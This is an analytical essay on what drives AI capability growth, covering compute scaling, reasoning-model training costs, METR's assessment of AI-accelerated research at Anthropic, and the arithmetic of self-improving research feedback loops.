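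The xLSTM is a modern redesign of the LSTM. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTMs performed better than transformers at equal compute. Among models of the best size for their compute budgets, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size performed about equally well. But an xLSTM needs less computation per token, so the same budget allows a larger model.

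This result suggests that attention isn't the only way to turn compute into capability. But a network with a running summary of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long document, whereas one with full attention can go back to the original tokens. Several developers have therefore built hybrids, such as AI21's Jamba (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), which keep full attention in a minority of layers and use methods that need less compute in the rest. The companies with the strongest models publish little about their designs, so outsiders don't know how far they have also replaced full attention.

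A rival design's success at moderate scale also doesn't prove that it would keep up in the largest runs, where a small difference in scaling slope matters most. Thousands of researchers have spent years tuning the transformer, so some of its lead may come from the money already invested in it.

Other developers might have found the transformer, or something equally good, if Google's researchers hadn't. Forethought argues that larger budgets make such discoveries easier. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, careless implementation could hide the transformer's sixfold or eightfold advantage over an LSTM. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, which would be hard to miss. If so, spending helped developers find the best design as well as scale it up.

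## Are reasoning models a new source of growth, or another way to spend compute?

Reasoning models are both a new source of growth and another way to use compute. When OpenAI introduced them in 2024, they improved some benchmark scores about as much as a training run ten times larger would have, with little extra training compute. Developers then extended the gains by using much more compute, both for reinforcement learning during training and for longer reasoning when the models answer questions. Analysts expected progress to slow once reinforcement learning required a lot of compute, but the main capability measures don't show a slowdown yet.

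### How developers make a reasoning model

To train a reasoning model, a developer starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. Many developers then train it on worked solutions, often written by another reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, writing out its working before it answers. A program checks the answers, so nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the working that led to correct answers more likely.

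Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning shows how little compute reinforcement learning can take. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft ran 90 rounds of training, each with eight attempts at 64 problems. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated some 460 million tokens. With 14 billion parameters and six operations per parameter per token, this training took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for the model's initial training. However, Microsoft had first trained the model on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, so it was building on reinforcement learning that OpenAI had paid for. DeepSeek's R1 generated far more tokens during reinforcement learning, about two trillion, which cost around $1 million, or about a fifth as much as its initial training.

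Reasoning models also use more compute after training, because they write out their working and every token takes compute to generate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Developers pay for this inference every time someone asks a question, on top of the one-time cost of training the model.

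### Better models from smaller training runs

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 in 2025, although OpenAI had very likely trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the likely reason with rough figures. If OpenAI spent $200 million on GPT-4.5's initial training and $2 million on its post-training, the new reasoning methods could match that performance with $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of post-training. Using these methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more training problems and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

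In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much a model should gain from ten times GPT-4's initial training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate, so it wasn't evidence that larger training runs had stopped working. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would compound to 56-fold over the same period, but the models that used the most compute weren't always the best.

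This is strong evidence against the spending explanation if capability is supposed to depend only on the size of the final training run, but not if research spending counts too. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

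But the broader version is too easy to defend if a rise in any budget counts as evidence for it. OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew 1.8-fold, more slowly than the cost of frontier training runs usually grows, while AI capability was improving faster than before. More money alone doesn't explain the faster improvement, since developers had also found a better way to spend it.

To estimate how much reasoning training improves a model, Epoch AI fitted a curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then calculated how much compute a model on that curve would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would need about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built o1 from. Across other benchmarks and pairs of models, most estimates were between 1 and 100 times, with a central value of about ten. The reasoning models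 probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

If training runs grow fivefold a year, they take about 17 months to become ten times larger. A gain of this size within a few months doesn't fit the momentum version of the exponential-growth account, which predicts that progress continues at its old pace. The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and models barely improved at working out where a photograph was taken.

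### Other causes of the speed-up in 2024

Reasoning models can't fully explain the speed-up, because models without reasoning also improved quickly in 2024. The table shows Epoch AI's capability scores for some of the best non-reasoning models of their time.

| Model | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
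| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11.4 points in two years, an average of about 6 points a year. But 11.1 of those points came in the second year, not far below the 14 points a year of reasoning models. Measurement error may exaggerate the contrast between the two years, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. Still, Epoch AI dates the overall acceleration to April 2024, which is also before the first reasoning models.

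Better training data probably contributed to the speed-up. The later non-reasoning models may also have benefited indirectly from reasoning. Epoch AI suspects, for example, that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on the outputs of reasoning models.

### What extra compute achieves

OpenAI's two charts for o1 show accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rising in roughly straight lines against the logarithms of reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared their slopes. A hundred times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. His rule of thumb can be written as

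accuracy = constant + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute) + 15 × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute)

with accuracy in percentage points. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The formula works only in the middle of the range, because accuracy can't go above 100%.

OpenAI's results for its next model, o3, fit this pattern. As reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold from the earliest version of o1 to the final version of o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%. The formula also implies that ten times as much reinforcement learning has about the same effect as three times as many reasoning tokens. OpenAI had given o3 ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 could match o1 with about a third of the tokens.

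Reinforcement learning is inefficient because it gives the model little feedback. A model may write 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and receive feedback only on whether its answer was right, whereas a model learning to predict text gets a correction for every token.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution. Ord read the slopes from a few points on one company's charts, and developers have probably improved their methods since. In one study of much smaller training runs, a better reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's formula would cut the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

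Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how much of the gain comes from training and how much from letting the model work longer, although both compare the same two Claude models. Ord attributes most of the gain to working longer, while Epoch AI divides it about equally. They differ partly because Epoch AI credits training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended thinking turned off, but some of that gain probably came from writing longer answers.

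Letting a model work longer can make up for weaker training only up to a point. When METR plotted time horizons against cost, each model's horizon eventually levelled off as spending rose. An older model may therefore never complete a task that a newer one can do at moderate cost.

### What an agent's work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's chart to estimate an hourly rate for AI agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. At their most economical task lengths, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer.

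Tasks near a model's limit cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it failed. Ord saw moderate evidence that unsustainable spending on inference was driving part of METR's trend. However, he had data on only a few models, and he thought METR's estimates of OpenAI's prices might be several times too high.

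Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose one model completes one-hour tasks for $10 each and its successor completes eight-hour tasks for $80 each. The successor is more capable at the same hourly rate. If it cost $800 per task instead, higher spending might explain much of the improvement.

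Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the economical kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. Ord's evidence is thin but based on measurements. His hourly rates already adjust for task length, and they still tend to be higher for models that can do longer tasks.

High prices may not last long. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

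If o3's cost of $350 an hour fell five- to tenfold a year, it would drop below the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. High costs would then delay the use of a new capability rather than prevent it. But the delay could be longer, because some of the savings come from distillation, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be more brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

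Some work can always be improved further. To measure returns on such work, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500.

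METR allowed the agents up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. People had contributed work worth about $250,000 to the project.

For small improvements, the best of these agents were cheaper than people, but spending more on them soon brought little further improvement. The test was hard because volunteers had already optimised the program heavily and the agents worked without human help. It also left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

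### A cheap gain that runs out

Developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning very quickly because they started with so little. The table shows how much each further tenfold increase would raise total training compute if the compute for initial training stayed the same.

| Increase in reinforcement learning, relative to initial training | Growth in total training compute |
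|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would be impossible in the foreseeable future. A chart xAI presented in July suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from that point.

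Reinforcement learning compute may have been growing tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. Once it makes up most of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, about fivefold a year. By Ord's formula, its contribution to accuracy would then fall from 45 points a year to about 10. Epoch AI had predicted that this growth could slow within about a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow with it. In September 2025 it still thought the fast growth couldn't last much more than another year.

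The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown. The best score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both rates are just under 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 continued the trend.

The slowdown may still be coming. Ord allowed for another 10- or 100-fold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning. At the old pace, that would have taken four to eight months and ended around the middle of 2026. Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether they have reached the expensive stage.

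Developers may also have found other ways to keep improving their models. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that they would return to larger training runs, and their compute budgets have grown enough to allow it. They also have more capacity to run models that reason at length. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure also accounts for the memory of chips and the connections between chips.

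The argument that reinforcement learning cannot stay cheap is sound, since it rests on simple arithmetic. But it implies a general slowdown only if developers find nothing to replace cheap reinforcement learning.

### Was Mythos a speed-up or a large training run?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, seemed to some observers to mark a new acceleration. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd found a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations. He also considered that Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors, that models might have learned general skills for long tasks, or that AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

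The main evidence for a large training run was that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A model five times as large needs five times as much training compute if the data stays the same, or 25 times as much if the data grows in proportion. Training compute usually grows about fivefold a year, so this would be one or two years' growth in a single step, and Anthropic couldn't repeat it every few months. But price is a weak guide to size, because a company can also charge more for a better model.

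Outside estimates put Mythos in line with the trend on Epoch AI's index. A reader of Todd's review pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they weren't independent evidence. Mythos could still have been a leap for Anthropic and normal progress for the industry if Anthropic had previously been behind.

Todd proposed watching whether the next major models were also above trend. On Epoch AI's index, their scores were close to the trend. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, growth of 14 points a year would bring the score to 161.7 in early June 2026 and 163.5 in late July. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, 0.8 points above that trend, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, 1.9 points below it.

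These results count against a lasting acceleration in publicly available models, though not decisively. Anthropic's index probably gives more weight to coding and other multi-step work, where Mythos was strongest. A large training run is also unlikely to explain the faster progress that METR later found inside Anthropic, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

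## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff use AI to do research. If that is right, AI accounts for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of Anthropic's current progress, a large contribution but well short of enough for a self-sustaining loop. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

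### How the loop works

AI research needs labour and R&D compute. Researchers think of better training methods, write code, and run experiments to find out which ideas work. When an idea works, the next model is more capable for the same training compute. If that model can do some of the researchers' work, the next improvement comes sooner.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough formula for combining the two inputs, which Thomas Kwa of METR uses:

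research effort = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, because researchers who think faster still have to wait for their experiments.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, since later ideas usually take more effort to find than earlier ones. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, measures them with a ratio:

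r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If research inputs double in a year while efficiency quadruples, r is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of inputs.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Suppose also that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, because the developer can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the next three take:

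| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |

When r = 1, the extra effort offsets the growing difficulty of the research, and efficiency grows exponentially. Progress slows down if r is below 1, and efficiency grows faster than any exponential if r is above 1. At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 14 months, so some limit missing from the formula would have to stop the growth.

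A closed loop therefore produces a plain exponential only if r is exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. But developers who increase staff and compute by a steady percentage each year get exponential software progress at any value of r, so steady growth in inputs is a more natural explanation than a feedback loop for the smooth trends of earlier years.

The threshold is higher if better software helps only with labour. If R&D compute is fixed, Greenblatt's exponents imply that r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

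AI doesn't yet do all the research, and developers are still adding staff and compute. Under these conditions, a weak feedback loop multiplies progress without sustaining itself. Suppose each unit of progress leads to another 0.2 units by improving the AI that helps with research. Those lead to 0.04 more, and so on, until the total approaches 1.25. If each unit leads to another 0.5, the total approaches 2. The loop sustains itself only when each unit leads to at least one more. In July 2026, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on whether feedback in AI research could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

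### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published its conclusions on 5 November. The company gave them unusually wide access. Zvi quotes METR's list of what it was given, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

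The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

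The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models behind this measurement, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from the 1.7 given in Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimates have risen, but they all lie within METR's interval, so they aren't good evidence that the speed-up is growing.

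METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and they told METR that fully autonomous work contributed much less. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

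The result surprised METR's team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. These researchers weren't looking to confirm a forecast, though researchers can also misread evidence that contradicts their expectations.

### Reasons for caution

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central claim, that AI caused most of the speed-up, because the public version leaves out most of the reasons for it.

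Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that disclosing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was accelerating research. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

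METR has some independence from AI companies because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models. In May, it also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, finding the conclusion about AI research inadequately supported (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and METR thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Alongside the November assessment, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

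Anthropic has incentives both to play up and to play down AI-driven acceleration. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But evidence of such acceleration could bring stricter regulation and trigger the company's own safety rules.

The measurement has weaknesses that access can't fix. Anthropic's index mostly tests tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. METR also warns that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% faster than the measured baseline, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. This possibility should be taken seriously because Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, as Todd suggested when Mythos appeared. METR could also have underestimated the speed-up, for example because automating more research tasks may accelerate progress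 further.

An independent check would help, but Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that he used little or no Anthropic data for this reason.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

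Effective compute grows through both training compute and software. If each supplied half of the old pace, as studies of past progress roughly suggest, then doubling that pace while training compute grows as before requires software progress to triple, from half the old pace to one and a half times it. Cotra thinks software progress would have to be two and a half to three times as fast, but widens the range to two to three because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

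Labour is also only one input to software progress. If labour and R&D compute matter equally, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar range of 3.5 to 7.4 times.

Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so they need a bigger boost to keep the new pace. Her final guess is a boost of about tenfold, meaning that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

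Anthropic's staff claim a boost of about this size, a match Cotra finds striking. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and making individuals faster doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

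People's past estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have been unreliable. In a METR experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold boost in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who could do four hours' work in every hour without it. Redwood Research thought such indifference very unlikely.

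Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa estimated what this implied for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model gives

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

In Kwa's calculations, the overall speed-up stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can replace researchers' other work. If researchers can't make much use of extra code without doing more of their other work too, they would spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive to raise output eightfold. If extra code can replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour would explain the same output.

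The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 cuts the eightfold gain to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to about two. Researchers also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. After these corrections, Kwa's central guess was about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

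With Greenblatt's exponents and unchanged R&D compute, a 2.5-fold boost to labour makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounted for half of the earlier pace, overall progress would be a third faster, at the bottom of METR's range. Kwa's data predate the newest internal models and leave out help with work other than coding. A 30% boost to that other work would raise his simplest estimate from 2.83 to 3.2. Getting from 3.2 to Cotra's tenfold figure would require either a very large improvement in a few months or much more help with research judgement than Anthropic reported in April, when it said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering. The code figures are clearer evidence of a real speed-up from AI than of a doubling.

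### How much credit belongs to compute?

Defenders of the spending explanation can also use Greenblatt's exponents to answer METR. AIs doing research need experiments, just as human researchers do, so R&D compute deserves some of the credit for what they achieve. Dividing METR's 80% in proportion to the exponents attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI labour (0.55 × 80) and 36% to R&D compute (0.45 × 80). Tadepalli reportedly got the same figures.

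This calculation assumes that the exponents are right and stay constant as AI takes over more work. It also assumes that labour and R&D compute both rose above their old trends by the same factor, which is harder to defend. The exponents describe how much each input matters when it grows, but an input that kept growing at its old rate can't explain why progress got faster. If AI raised effective labour tenfold, R&D compute would have to be ten times above trend to get 36% of the credit. Anthropic's spending on compute roughly quadruples each year, so R&D compute is unlikely to be that far above trend. If it was three times above trend, it would get 22% of the credit and AI labour 58%.

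Even so, the reply identifies a gap in METR's public case. Inference compute matters as well as training compute because, as Dean Ball pointed out, AI labour runs on it. METR saw Anthropic's figures for spending on agents, but outsiders can't use them to work out how much each factor contributed.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has become more expensive, which supports a broader version of the spending argument. Suppose a developer triples its spending and its pace of progress doubles. AI may have improved the developer's research, but each unit of progress now costs 1.5 times as much, and the faster pace might not last if the budget were cut. This makes a self-sustaining loop less plausible, but it doesn't show that AI contributed little, since progress might have cost even more without AI's help.

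Revenue can also create a feedback loop, because better models earn more money and developers use it to buy more compute. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. This loop could speed up progress even if AI did no research, though it would depend on customers continuing to pay.

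### A speed-up is only part of the pace

Explaining why progress got faster is different from explaining progress. Suppose Anthropic used to advance one unit a year and now advances two. If AI caused 80% of the extra unit, it accounts for 0.8 of the two, or 40% of current progress. If it caused 44% of the extra unit, it accounts for 22%. The answer also depends on how large the speed-up was:

| New pace, relative to the old | AI's share of current progress if it caused 80% of the speed-up | If it caused 44% |
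|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18% | 10% |
| 2 times | 40% | 22% |
| 3 times | 53% | 29% |

According to METR's central figures, 60% of Anthropic's current progress still comes from the factors behind its earlier pace and from other recent changes. Rising compute and human research account for most of that 60%. Headlines about METR's report easily give the mistaken impression that AI now does most of the work of improving AI.

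The table may understate how much Anthropic now depends on AI. If the company stopped using AI for research, its pace could fall below 60% of today's, because its researchers would be working without AI on problems that a year of fast progress had made harder.

### Will the acceleration compound?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In the filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this condition.

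Cotra believes it already has. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two and its interval extends down to 1.5, so the published numbers alone don't settle the question. Cotra is more concerned that the speedup will compound. If a model that makes researchers ten times as fast helps them build a better model, they will soon be faster still. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this compounding implies superintelligence within a year.

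Naam reached a very different conclusion in September, two months before METR's report. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means how much further progress each unit of progress produces, his estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%.

METR's estimates of AI's share of current progress can be compared with Naam's estimate. In a steady loop, that share equals the loop's strength, because it is the part of progress that earlier progress generates. If the share is 40%, the strength is 0.4, and the loop would need to be 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself. If the share is 22%, the loop would need to be about 4.5 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range. METR's central estimate is therefore much more favourable to the feedback version than Naam's, but under both estimates the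 loop is too weak to continue on its own.

This comparison is rough and may overstate the loop's strength. Some of AI's contribution comes from developers buying more inference compute, and some may be a one-time gain as researchers learn to use agents. But as AI takes over more of the research, progress depends more on AI and less on growth in human staff, so a loop that is too weak today could cross the threshold later. Cotra's extrapolation requires this to happen quickly.

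The evidence on autonomy gives little sign that AI is about to speed up its own development. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of Anthropic's research, Claude does at least large chunks of the work under close direction. It isn't fully autonomous in any part the company has measured.

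Naam adds that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An agent that couldn't recover from a failure would finish a project of ten such tasks 22% of the time. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. METR's report partly challenges this view, because Anthropic seems to have obtained a large speed-up from assistance alone, so unreliable agents can matter a great deal when people correct them.

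METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration and found no evidence of significant limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, R&D compute or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### Would the loop work without more compute?

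If AI eventually does all the research, whether progress accelerates or slows down depends on r, the ratio of software progress to growth in research inputs. Researchers estimate r from past software progress, so r is as uncertain as their estimates of that progress. Suppose research inputs triple each year. If software efficiency doubles each year, r is 0.6 and progress slows down. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, r is 2.1 and progress keeps accelerating. Both rates are within the range that Anson Ho considers plausible.

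Estimates of r based on past progress may also be too high. Gundlach's team found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of training runs, and other methods may behave the same way. Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers for mixture of experts. In the example, the method makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it, and four times as efficient after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to research would overestimate what research could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. In a fast software loop, compute would barely grow between the discovery of a method and its use.

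Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small, because AI companies probably measure efficiency over short periods. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use its new methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a comparison with last year's methods is less misleading than one with the networks of 2017.

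On a logarithmic scale, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold reduces measured software progress, and therefore r, by about a quarter. This could change the forecast if r is close to Davidson's threshold of 1. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which implies a fizzle, whereas an estimate of 2 would fall only to 1.5. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish such comparisons, which would require training models with their newest methods at last year's scale.

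## How have forecasts from each explanation fared, and what follows if spending slows?

Forecasters on both sides have mixed records. People who extended the most recent trend have done best, but their success reveals little about what drives the trend. If growth in spending slows, the most explicit model implies that growth in time horizons will slow in proportion. But the ratio between the two growth rates has already changed once, in 2024, when progress sped up although training compute grew at its usual rate.

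### Forecasts that extended a line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR introduced its time-horizon method and used it to extrapolate. It started from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, or about seven months. A time horizon of one month of human work is roughly eight doublings away, so METR projected that AI would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release, in autumn 2029. METR called this extrapolation naive.

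At that pace, the best model would have reached about two and a half hours in February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide confidence interval that started at five hours. The researchers had expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and automated AI research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. The speed-up came in 2024, when the best horizons were still under an hour, so automated research probably did not cause it.

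Ajeya Cotra, who had more recent data, was also too cautious. In January 2026, she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. She had mostly extended the long-run trend, adding a little in case the recent pace continued. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, which is at the top of her first range and less than half her second guess. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

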